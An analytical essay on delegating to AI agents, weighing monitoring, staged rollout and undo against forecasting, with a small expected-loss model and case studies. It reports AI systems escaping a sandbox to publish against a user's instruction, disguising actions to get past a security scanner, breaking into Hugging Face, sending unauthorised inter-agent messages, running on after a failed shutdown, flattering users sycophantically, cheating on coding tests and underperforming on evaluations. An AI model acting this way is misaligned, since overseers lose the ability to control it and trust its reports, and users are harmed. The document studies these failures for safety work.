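# Monitoring and reversibility as substitutes for accurate forecasts of AI agent behaviour

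## How monitoring and undo change what must be forecast

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, for example by running code, changing files or sending messages. The owner of a small mail-order firm might ask one to go through the customer records, merge the duplicates, delete the accounts that nobody has used for five years, and write to every customer whose card has expired. The agent chooses the steps and carries them out through tool calls, each a single request to a tool, such as a request to delete one record. Delegation means giving an agent a goal and the authority to choose and take the steps towards it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that splitting a job into parts is not delegation without this authority.

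The agent might merge two customers who share a name, delete accounts that the firm needs for its tax returns, or send one customer's details to another. Before handing over the job, the owner can forecast how likely the agent is to misbehave, whether by mistake or by pursuing something she did not ask for, and how much harm would follow. She can base this forecast on tests, the developer's reports or the agent's record with similar work, but all of these have gaps. Tomašev and colleagues point to experiments in which leading language models deliberately underperformed on tests, or detected that they were being tested, so an agent that passes its tests may still misbehave at work.

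The owner can also prepare for her forecast to be wrong. Monitoring means observing an agent's actions or reasoning, during or after the work, to find misbehaviour. It can run continuously, at intervals, or only when an event triggers it. In a staged rollout, she expands the agent's users, tasks or permissions step by step and decides at each step whether to continue. For example, the agent might process fifty records today and the rest next week if the fifty look right. She can also try to keep the agent's actions reversible. An action is reversible if someone with the means and authority can restore the state that preceded it. A rollback returns a system to an earlier recorded state, as when she restores last night's copy of the customer database or a developer replaces a released model with its predecessor. Compensation, such as a refund, offsets harm without restoring the earlier state.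 An action is irreversible when nobody can undo its effects or adequately compensate for them, as when a stranger has learned a customer's home address.

Whether an action is reversible depends on the deployment as well as the action. Tomašev and colleagues list deleting a database among their irreversible tasks, along with making a financial trade and emailing an outsider. A good backup makes the deletion reversible but does not help with the email. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which proposes a classification of agent actions, accordingly treats reversibility as a declared contract for recovery, and a promise to restore from a captured copy depends on guarantees about the deployment. Engineers have also drawn finer distinctions. *Revisable by Design* (2026), for instance, also counts an action as irreversible if it can be compensated for only at a prohibitive cost.

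Monitoring, staged rollout and reversibility may let an owner sensibly delegate to an agent with a less accurate forecast of how often it will misbehave. Two older arguments support this claim, one about machines that act faster than people can follow and the other about technologies whose effects nobody can foresee.

### Wiener on speed and information

Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the view that people can interfere with a machine whenever they like because people made it. His main examples were game-playing programs. A checkers program of the time could use the record of past games to work out which weighting of factors had gone with winning, then play on with that weighting. After 10 to 20 hours it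 could beat its programmer, who had supplied the learning method but could no longer follow the tactics. Wiener allowed that people might in principle come to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might do so long after it had finished its task, when criticism could no longer prevent anything.

He therefore warned that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" before it is complete, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we gave it is the one we really want.

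Wiener thought an operator needed data as well as the power to stop a machine. He compared paralysis, in which a patient cannot move, with locomotor ataxia. An ataxic patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand up either, because he gets no reliable signals about the position of his limbs. An operator who has a working off switch but does not know what the machine is doing resembles the ataxic patient, because "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off," as Wiener put it.

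His everyday examples separate two kinds of lateness. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output can halt the line at any moment, but he goes bankrupt with a stock of unsalable bottles because he learns only afterwards that he should have stopped six months earlier. The owner's problem is detection delay, the time between a harmful action and its discovery by someone able to respond. The sorcerer's apprentice, who has set a broom to carry water, knows that something is wrong. His problem is response time, because if he had to search his master's library for the charm that stops the broom, he might drown before he found it. In both stories, time is running out on the recovery window, the period between the harmful action and the moment its harm becomes permanent.

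The definition of detection delay requires "someone able to respond", a condition that can also fail in organisations. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how institutions correct their use of AI, describes an advisory panel that knows of a problem, but nothing changes because its findings never reach the people who control contracts or deployment. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) repeats much of Wiener's argument for present-day agents. It argues that people struggle to oversee systems that work at superhuman speed and scale, especially when several agents interact, and that kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective.

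Arthur Samuel, an American computer scientist, disputed Wiener's premise in the same journal that September. He wrote that a machine's apparent intentions are its programmer's, either specified in advance or derived from the specified ones by the programmer's rules. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the passage. Samuel may be right about where the intentions come from, but a bottle factory that follows its owner's instructions exactly still ruins him if he hears about the surplus too late.

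Wiener warned that people should be sure of the purpose they give a machine if they cannot interfere with it in time. It does not follow that people who can interfere with an AI agent can safely be less sure of its purpose. Someone who wants to rely on monitoring and undo needs a separate argument for that, and some idea of how much certainty is still needed.

### Collingridge on decisions that are easy to correct

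David Collingridge, a British historian of science, came closer to supplying that argument. He studied technologies that spread over decades, such as the car and nuclear power. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he described the "dilemma of control", which Croy (1996) quotes and reconstructs in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. People can easily change a technology early in its life, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so; "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow." In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have altered the design and use of the car, but they could not have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Later generations could see the harm, but by then too many other technologies depended on the car for it to be changed easily.

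*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which applies Collingridge's dilemma to AI, notes that he did not regard it as insurmountable. He thought most attempts to escape it had tried to improve prediction, and he expected these to fail because people who decide about a new technology cannot list its possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities. He advised them to choose decisions that are easy to correct, a property he called corrigibility. By his criteria, a decision is highly corrigible if, should it turn out to be mistaken, people can discover the mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can undo that damage quickly and cheaply.

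Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, recover some of Collingridge's advice that later writers have neglected. He preferred systems made of many small units to a few large ones, because a small unit is cheaper to abandon. When nobody knew in advance what remedying a mistake would cost, he favoured options with low fixed costs. He also wanted technologies to be insensitive to error, meaning that mistakes can be found and remedied quickly and make little difference to the final pay-off. The reasoning behind a staged rollout is much the same.

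Croy's criticism is that Collingridge leaves no way to decide how much to spend on monitoring and correction. Monitoring costs money, errors cost money until they are corrected, and correction takes time. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring for it either. Developers cannot put all their resources into detecting and correcting errors, so they must choose how much to spend. If the errors turn out to be trivial or rare, the money is wasted, and only a prediction can show that they will be serious enough to justify the expense. Collingridge answered that one can judge a system's flexibility by inspecting the system, without information about how it will interact with its environment. Croy replied that people develop technologies to gain benefits that exceed the costs, not to gain flexibility, and that comparing benefits with costs requires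 information about the environment.

The reply seems right, though it weakens Collingridge's position less than Croy suggests. Needing some prediction does not mean needing a precise one, and Croy himself ends by recommending corrigible options wherever people can predict only by degrees. The record since 1980 also gives Collingridge some support. Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, treats knowledge of a risk and control over it as separate conditions, and argues that strong control can make up for weak knowledge. His main cases are civil aviation and nuclear power. The risk of their worst accidents is hard to calculate because these accidents are rare and have tangled causes, yet operators have kept the harm low with redundant layers of safety, training and built-in monitoring. Parson cautions that a few decades with few deaths cannot establish the rate of very rare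 disasters. Pollution controls have typically arrived after the harm and then caught up, which he counts as success only if the environment does not suddenly collapse or change irreversibly in the meantime.

A job given to an agent poses Collingridge's dilemma on a much shorter timescale. Before a tool call, stopping is easy but the effects of the call are uncertain, while afterwards the effects are visible but may be hard to reverse. The mail-order owner has an advantage over the lawmakers of 1908 because she faces the same kind of job repeatedly and can keep a record of how each one went.

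### A simple model

A small model makes the claim precise enough to test. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and neither Wiener nor Collingridge wrote it down. Delegation pays when

B − c > p × L × (1 − q × r)

Here B is the benefit of the job, and c is the cost of the safeguards, including the hours people spend on false alarms. The chance that the agent misbehaves is p, and L is the loss if it does and nobody corrects it. The chance that someone detects the misbehaviour early enough to act within the recovery window is q, and r is the share of the loss that this person can then undo.

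The right-hand side is the expected loss. Misbehaviour occurs with probability p. Someone catches it in time with probability q, which reduces the loss from L to L × (1 − r). Otherwise, the full loss L remains. The probability-weighted average of these two losses is L × (1 − q × r).

Dividing both sides by L × (1 − q × r) gives the tolerable failure rate, the highest probability of misbehaviour at which delegation is still worth the expected loss. Suppose the job is worth 10 and an uncorrected failure causes a loss of 1,000.

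| Safeguards | c | q | r | Tolerable failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| Monitoring catches 95% of failures in time | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | about 13% |
| Monitoring catches half of them in time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.98 | about 1.8% |
| Monitoring catches none in time | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.9% |

Without safeguards, the owner must establish that the agent misbehaves in fewer than one job in a hundred, but good safeguards raise that limit to about one in eight. A forecast of "somewhere between 0.5% and 5%" is precise enough for her only if she has good safeguards. She also needs less testing with them. If test runs are independent and representative, and she notices every failure, she needs about 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, but only 22 to be equally confident that it is below 13%.

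Most of this gain disappears when monitoring deteriorates. At q = 0.5 the tolerable rate is back near where it started, even though the undo system is unchanged. At q = 0 it is lower than with no safeguards at all, because the owner has paid for a backup that nobody will know to use. Safeguards raise the tolerable rate only if q × r is larger than c/B, which is one tenth here. The formula treats q and r alike, so an excellent monitor with a useless undo system does no better than the reverse, which is Wiener's point about ataxia and paralysis.

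Croy's objection also fits the model. Safeguards are worth buying only if they save more than they cost, that is, if p × L × q × r exceeds c. With the good safeguards of the example, this holds when p is above roughly 0.1%, so an owner who knew that her agent failed once in ten thousand jobs should not buy them. An owner therefore does need to predict p before buying, as Croy insisted, but a rough prediction is enough, because monitored delegation is the best choice for every failure rate between 0.1% and 13%, a more than hundredfold range.

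The model simplifies by assuming that the owner gets the full benefit even when the agent misbehaves, that a loss twice as large is twice as bad for her, and that safeguards don't change p. The last assumption is doubtful because an agent might behave better under observation, and an owner who trusts her backups might hand over riskier jobs. The model also has no separate term for staged rollout. If the owner starts with a tenth of the records, the benefit and the possible loss both shrink to about a tenth, so the tolerable failure rate stays the same. But she gains evidence about p, q and r while the possible loss is still small.

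### What still has to be forecast

The good result in the table depends on q = 0.95, and that figure is easy to get wrong. It must be the share of the agent's misbehaviour that the monitor catches in time. Suppose an agent does 10,000 jobs and misbehaves in 100 of them. A monitor that never raises an alarm judges 99% of the jobs correctly, but its q is zero. Measuring q requires collecting or staging real instances of misbehaviour and counting how many the monitor catches in time, which is awkward when misbehaviour is rare. Staged failures may also be easier to spot than natural ones. Measuring q is harder still when the agent conceals what it is doing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that monitoring by users may catch even an agent that is trying to hide the problems it causes, provided it is not capable enough to hide them effectively. An estimate of q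 for such an agent therefore includes a forecast of how well it can conceal its behaviour.

Overestimating q, the chance that the owner notices a failure, can turn an expected gain into an expected loss. If the true failure rate is 5% and q is 0.95, she gains an expected 5.6 or so per job. If she believes q is 0.95 but it is actually 0.5, she loses an expected 16.5 per job. She has replaced the difficult question of how often the agent fails with the question of how often she would notice, which helps only if the second question is easier to answer.

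Late detection can lower q even when the monitor catches every error. Detection delay plus response time must be shorter than the recovery window. Suppose that the firm keeps each night's backup for seven days, the owner checks the agent's work thoroughly every Friday, and a restoration takes a day. If the agent makes an error on Tuesday, she finds it three days later and restores the records by Saturday. If it makes one an hour after the Friday check, she doesn't find it for almost a week, and the last good copy is deleted before she can finish restoring it. If errors fall evenly over the week, one in seven is beyond recovery, so q cannot exceed about 0.86 however carefully she reads. With r at 0.98, the tolerable failure rate is then 5.6%. Keeping the backups for one more day raises it to 45%, if the extra storage costs almost nothing. She can make this change without learning anything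 new about the agent, but she has to know how long the recovery window is, which requires a forecast of how harm develops.

An action can cause harm even when recovery comes in time. *Can You Undo It?* notes that an action may hurt people or use up their time before anyone compensates them, so its classification of actions is not meant to replace limits based on severity or on the agent's permissions. In the model, such harm lowers r.

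The largest simplification is using a single set of values for p, L, q and r. Each kind of failure has its own values, so the right-hand side of the formula is a sum with one term for each kind. Suppose the agent wrongly deletes records in 5% of jobs, and the owner has the good monitoring and backups from the table. The expected loss is 3.45, which leaves 5.55 of the benefit after the safeguards are paid for. Now suppose the agent might also send confidential details to an outsider, again at a loss of 1,000. Backups can't undo a leak, so r is zero, and the owner must be confident that leaks happen in fewer than about 0.56% of jobs. Before she bought any safeguards, the limit for both kinds of failure together was 1%. She can now forecast deletions very roughly, but she still has to forecast leaks as accurately as ever.

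She does not have to make every such forecast, because she can withhold the permission instead. If the agent may draft messages but a person sends them, most of the leaks become drafts that somebody can correct. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) generalises this into a rule for designers that the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it deserves before anyone allows it. Under this rule, designers judge repair by consequences, since restoring a local file does not recall a release that has already gone out. The most extreme failures end all further correction, such as the machine-run nuclear war that Wiener feared, in which people would probably be wiped out before they had enough experience to program the machine well.

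To apply the rule, the owner has to sort the agent's possible actions in advance into those she can repair and those she cannot. She will base this on the failures she has thought of. If the agent fails in a way she has not thought of, she may have no monitor that detects the failure and no backup that covers it, in which case q and r in the model are both close to zero.

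## OpenAI's long-horizon model: limited use, a pause and a monitored return

Limited use under observation can expose failures that nobody thought to test for, if the people watching recognise them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes such a case, involving an unreleased general-purpose model that the company designed to work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing guess in geometry about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Only people inside OpenAI could use the model, and the company limited and monitored their access. It does not say how many people had access.

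### What the tests missed

OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations did not capture what the new model did in use. Earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox (an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems), but the new model often kept trying.

In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a method that improved the result considerably. Its user had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions told entrants to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. The sandbox should have blocked the post, but after an hour the model found a weakness in it and published its entry. Earlier models had faced the same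 conflict and abandoned that part of the task.

In another incident, the model noticed that other systems had already solved the problem it was working on, and tried to obtain their private solutions. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it disguised what it was doing to get past the scanner. It stated this purpose in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning.

OpenAI evidently expected that something might go wrong, because it restricted the model and monitored it. But it had not predicted these particular failures, or that a model able to work for longer would also spend longer looking for ways around an obstacle. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a run went on, a weakness that short tests would hardly reveal.

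Real use may not have been the only way to discover all this. The contest entry came from an internal evaluation of the model's abilities, so a similar safety test might have exposed the problem if it had run long enough and somebody had checked for unauthorised posts. In a half-hour test, the agent would have appeared well behaved. OpenAI's work was also easier because the model did not conceal its evasions.

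### What the pause could undo

OpenAI paused internal use because of these incidents. This prevented the model from repeating them, and OpenAI could enforce the pause because it had never released the model to anyone else. The pause also gave the company time to build new tests and safeguards.

The pause could not undo what the model had already done. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub entry, but several contestants had seen it and used the method in their own entries. Six successive record-setting entries cite it. Claude Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, produced one of them while another company was evaluating it on the contest. The disclosure became irreversible within hours or days, but it did little harm because it revealed only a better way to train a small model.

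A restricted stage keeps losses small only if its boundary holds. OpenAI had relied on the sandbox to keep the model's work private, in effect wrongly forecasting that the model could not get out. OpenAI explained in a later technical report that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations also crossed such a boundary in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

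### Monitoring whole sequences of actions

Many safeguards for AI agents check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. These safeguards fail when each action is acceptable but the sequence is not. For example, the mail-order firm's agent might be allowed to read customer records and to write files to a folder that suppliers can see. Neither action breaks a rule, but together they let the agent share the records with suppliers.

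OpenAI therefore added a monitor that follows the agent's whole sequence of actions as it grows and looks for signs that the agent is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. If the monitor finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the work and lets it continue if the alarm was false. The agent can't act while paused, so a slow human response delays the work but doesn't allow further damage. The company also made long sessions easier for users to inspect, trained the model to remember instructions over longer runs, and turned the failures it had observed into new evaluations. It reports that models which did better on these evaluations also behaved more safely in use.

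To decide whether to restore staff access to the model, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations from internal use in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI describes everything they missed as low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and, by 20 July, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

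The replays are the right kind of evidence because they test the monitor on real misbehaviour, but there isn't much of it. OpenAI does not say how many replays it ran or what share the monitor caught. The replays were inexact because the model does not always repeat the same action and OpenAI could not reconstruct every environment perfectly. OpenAI also does not say whether it kept the replayed cases separate from those it had used to improve the model, and a system usually does better on problems its builders have already studied. The account is OpenAI's own, and press coverage such as NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* relies on it.

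The severity ratings are also open to doubt. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill in its computing environment, but the command timed out before it ran. The low rating may be fair, because any damage would have been confined to that environment, but it was luck that no damage occurred. Anyone forecasting what the agent will do next time should count this case as a failure.

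OpenAI made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to reduce needless interruptions. Each adjustment may also change what the monitor misses. The company says it is doing this without weakening the safeguards, but it can know that only by repeating the replays.

Monitoring must be paired with a way to stop the agent. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) describes a further incident in September, in which monitoring flagged a breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

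### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already learned in 2025 how much depends on how many people are using a model when a failure is discovered. In April, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of honest or useful answers. GPT-4o was acting as a chatbot giving advice rather than an agent with tools, but OpenAI had also tested, released, monitored and withdrawn the update.

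OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the more detailed of two post-mortems, describes the signals the company had before release. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of other users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a launch measured it. The company gave more weight to the evaluations and the A/B test than to the testers' unease, and released the model.

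The numbers were misleading partly because the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so an A/B test that counts their approval is unlikely to detect sycophancy. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check.

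OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. It started a full rollback on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore had the update for roughly four days before the rollback began and five before it ended. This was quick for a software company, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had seriously harmed one in ten thousand of them, it would have harmed up to 50,000 people.

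The rollback restored the old model but did not undo the update's effects on users. OpenAI acknowledged that the update could validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse, and that such conversations can cause distress. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported replies that supported delusions and destructive ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg report that a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. A person who had asked in earnest would already have read the answer, and someone who had left a job or stopped speaking to a relative with the model's encouragement would still face the consequences after the rollback.

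Nobody knows how often this happened. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the episode, argues that ChatGPT was already reinforcing some users' delusions before the update, and that the update made the problem much worse. Restoring the previous version could at best return harm to its previous rate.

The two cases differ most in who was exposed. The long-horizon model's failures reached a restricted group of staff and some outsiders who saw one public post. The GPT-4o update was going out to everyone, and OpenAI took three days from the start of that rollout to recognise the failure. It had left almost no time to learn anything between the small A/B test and the full release. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy, consider blocking launches based on testers' impressions, and sometimes add an opt-in trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

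### What a clean stage proves

A stage of a rollout is clean if nobody has found a failure in it. How much this proves depends on the number of runs. Suppose that the agent fails with probability p in each run, and that the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The mail-order owner therefore needed about 300 clean runs to be confident of a failure rate below 1%. After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, at least 95% of stages of that length would have contained a failure.

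Drug researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. The rule gives an upper limit and should not be mistaken for an estimate, since an agent that never fails would also produce 300 clean runs. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that companies can overstate the frequency of an unobserved side effect when they report it as 3/n.

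The bound gives little support for a large expansion. If a stage of n runs has no failures and the next stage has ten times as many runs, an agent that fails at the upper bound will produce an expected 10n × 3/n = 30 failures, whether n is 300 or 3,000. An owner who relies on the rule alone should therefore expand tenfold only if she could tolerate about 30 failures. She probably could if each failure were a wrongly merged record that she can restore, but if each were a leaked address, she would need other evidence or a smaller step.

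The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. If the owner's checks reveal only half of the failures, 300 apparently clean runs give an upper bound of 2% rather than 1%, and if the checks reveal none, the runs give no upper bound at all. The A/B test of GPT-4o revealed almost none of the model's sycophancy, however many people took part. The test may also have been too short, since OpenAI later blamed itself for focusing on immediate feedback and neglecting how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

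A monitor needs the same scrutiny. Suppose that OpenAI's replays had contained 20 serious misbehaviours and that the monitor had caught every one. OpenAI could then have been 95% confident only that the monitor catches at least 86% of serious misbehaviour similar to what it had replayed. This figure comes from the exact formula, because 3/n is slightly too high for so few cases.

Independence is hard to achieve with AI agents. If an owner runs ten tasks 30 times each, and success depends almost entirely on the task, her 300 runs give her little more evidence than ten would, and the upper bound is about 26%. Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so a single unusual situation can make many of them fail together. They may also influence one another. In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found that agents working on separate tasks had exchanged messages through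 shared infrastructure, and that the messages drew other agents away from their assigned goals.

An early failure rate also applies to later tasks only if they resemble the earlier ones, and a staged rollout usually moves on to harder or longer work. In the same evaluation, no model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. Agents were also more likely to join in the messaging when they had more room to reason. A first stage of short, solvable tasks would have given a reassuringly low failure rate that did not apply to the later tasks.

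Even on identical tasks, an agent may behave differently at different stages. After the breach, OpenAI tested how readily a model would compromise outside infrastructure under the software and instructions that its customers use. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 compared with the research setup. With a difference this large, a failure rate measured in one setup may be almost useless for predicting the rate in another. An owner who tests an agent with strict instructions and later relaxes them would see the tendency rise. A model that can tell when people are testing it poses a worse problem. It might behave well through every small stage and misbehave only when it has wide permissions, and no number of clean runs can rule this out.

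Developers also change agents between stages. OpenAI retrained the long-horizon model and gave it a new monitor before returning it to staff, so any good behaviour before the pause was evidence about a different system, and the count of clean runs restarted at zero. Several weeks without a serious circumvention might put the upper bound on the risk of one at 1% per session or at 0.01%, depending on the number of sessions, which OpenAI has not published.

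### Bumpers: detect, rewind, repeat

Anthropic's essay *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) turns this sequence of discovery, pause and return into a plan for training AI systems. The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutters. The author, an Anthropic researcher, presents the opinions as personal. The essay focuses on early systems that match human experts in some important fields. If such a system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, it might sabotage the research that people hand over to it.

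Developers start with a model trained on large amounts of text, then fine-tune it, or train it further, to be a helpful and honest agent. At several points they audit it with many methods at once, such as inspecting its internal workings or trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again with a changed procedure. They repeat this until the warning signs stop, or change plans if they keep failing in the same way. They continue to monitor the model after release, and if they find a serious warning sign, they look for the cause again.

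The plan is unusually explicit about substituting detection for prediction. The author thinks that nobody will soon be able to predict reliably whether a given attempt to align a model will succeed, but expects that some known technique would reveal a dangerously misaligned model before it causes unrecoverable harm. No single technique is reliable enough, but the essay argues that half a dozen good ones together should be, because a model would have to evade all of them at once. Anthropic used a small version of the loop when tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed that the model was cheating on coding tasks. Anthropic adjusted the training, which reduced the cheating but didn't eliminate it, and released the model anyway.

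Repetition weakens the tests, as the author acknowledges. Each time developers reject a model and train another, they select for models that pass, including misaligned models that the tests cannot recognise. Suppose that the tests miss 5% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one, and that every attempt is independent. If half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, a model that passes has about a 5% chance of being misaligned. If 95% of attempts do, the chance is almost one half, even though the tests are equally accurate. Developers therefore still need some idea of how often their training produces misaligned models. They can estimate this roughly from the number of attempts needed to get a pass, which averages about two in the first case and about ten in the second. In practice, the danger may grow with each attempt if changes that remove the warning signs teach the model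 to hide its aims.

The author thinks that developers with a full set of excellent tests might safely repeat the loop thousands of times, while those with only two or three might fail after a handful of repetitions. Researchers can check the tests by deliberately building a misaligned model and trying to get it past them. If the model passes, the tests are inadequate, but catching it is only weak evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

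Warning signs can also be ambiguous, since an error may look like deliberate bad behaviour, and experts then have to judge whether to rewind. Rewinding may mean discarding much of an expensive training run, which a developer under competitive pressure may be reluctant to do. Above all, the author expects the plan to start failing once models reason much better than people, because they might then find ways past the tests that no human tester would think of. Developers therefore have to forecast when a model will reach that point. They can recover from misjudging its aims, but if they underestimate its ability to hide them, they may end up with a dangerous model that has passed every test.

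### Why published weights cannot be withdrawn

All these rollbacks depended on the developer's control of the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. OpenAI could switch ChatGPT's users back to an older GPT-4o because the model ran on computers under its control. After the Hugging Face breach, it shut down the family of internal research models that had driven most of the attack, isolated their weights in restricted storage, and removed the copies researchers had kept elsewhere. A developer who publishes weights loses this control. It can take down the download page and release a better version, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers or make anyone switch. It also cannot see what those copies are doing, and the people who hold them can remove any monitor that came with them or retrain the model for another purpose. The developer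 can still proceed in stages before publication, for instance by offering the model through its own service for some months. But the decision to publish has to rest on a forecast of everything people might do with the weights afterwards, including with tools that do not yet exist.

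## How people supervise Claude agents in practice

A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can observe how closely customers supervise it, and Anthropic published a study of this in February 2026. The study is relevant to q, the chance that someone detects misbehaviour in time to act, because q depends on what supervisors do with their controls.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sources. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Anthropic's Claude models. The API serves thousands of customers with many kinds of agent, but Anthropic cannot reliably link one request to the next, so it had to judge each call separately. The second source is Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, whose sessions Anthropic can follow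 from start to finish. Claude classified the data because privacy constraints kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting it themselves. The staff checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could.

On the API, 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of calls.

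People were less involved in harder tasks. On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% of calls had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give their agents more freedom.

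### From approving to interrupting

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

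Anthropic concludes that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users check each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore advises governments against requiring human approval of every action, a rule it expects to cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would prefer that governments ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene.

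This is plausible, but the figures have other explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approval. The data also cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Some of the difference may reflect who these heavy users are rather than what they learned from practice.

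Not every interruption is a sign of vigilance. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic does not report how many errors passed without an interruption, which is the number needed to estimate q.

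Another difference is that a person approves an action before it happens but interrupts after the work has begun. This hardly matters for a bad edit to a file, because the programmer can restore the old version, but it matters a great deal for an email, which can't be taken back once sent. An agent can also delete a database in seconds, perhaps before anyone interrupts. Someone who moves from approving actions to watching the agent is therefore relying on its actions being reversible.

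Claude can also stop itself. It paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Because a pause can come before any harm, it could prevent even an irreversible mistake. However, only 11% of Claude's stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, while 35% were to offer a choice between approaches. An agent also has no reason to ask when it is confidently wrong about what its user wants, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

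### From calls to tasks

The figure of 0.8% makes irreversible actions sound rare, but people delegate tasks, and a task may contain many calls. If each call had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, the chance that a task of n calls contained at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.008)ⁿ

A task of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible call. Tasks of that size are not unusual. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that each prompt in Claude Code set off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100, and that a typical session had about four turns. At the same rate of irreversible calls, the chance would be 8% for ten calls, roughly one prompt, and 27% for 40 calls, roughly one session.

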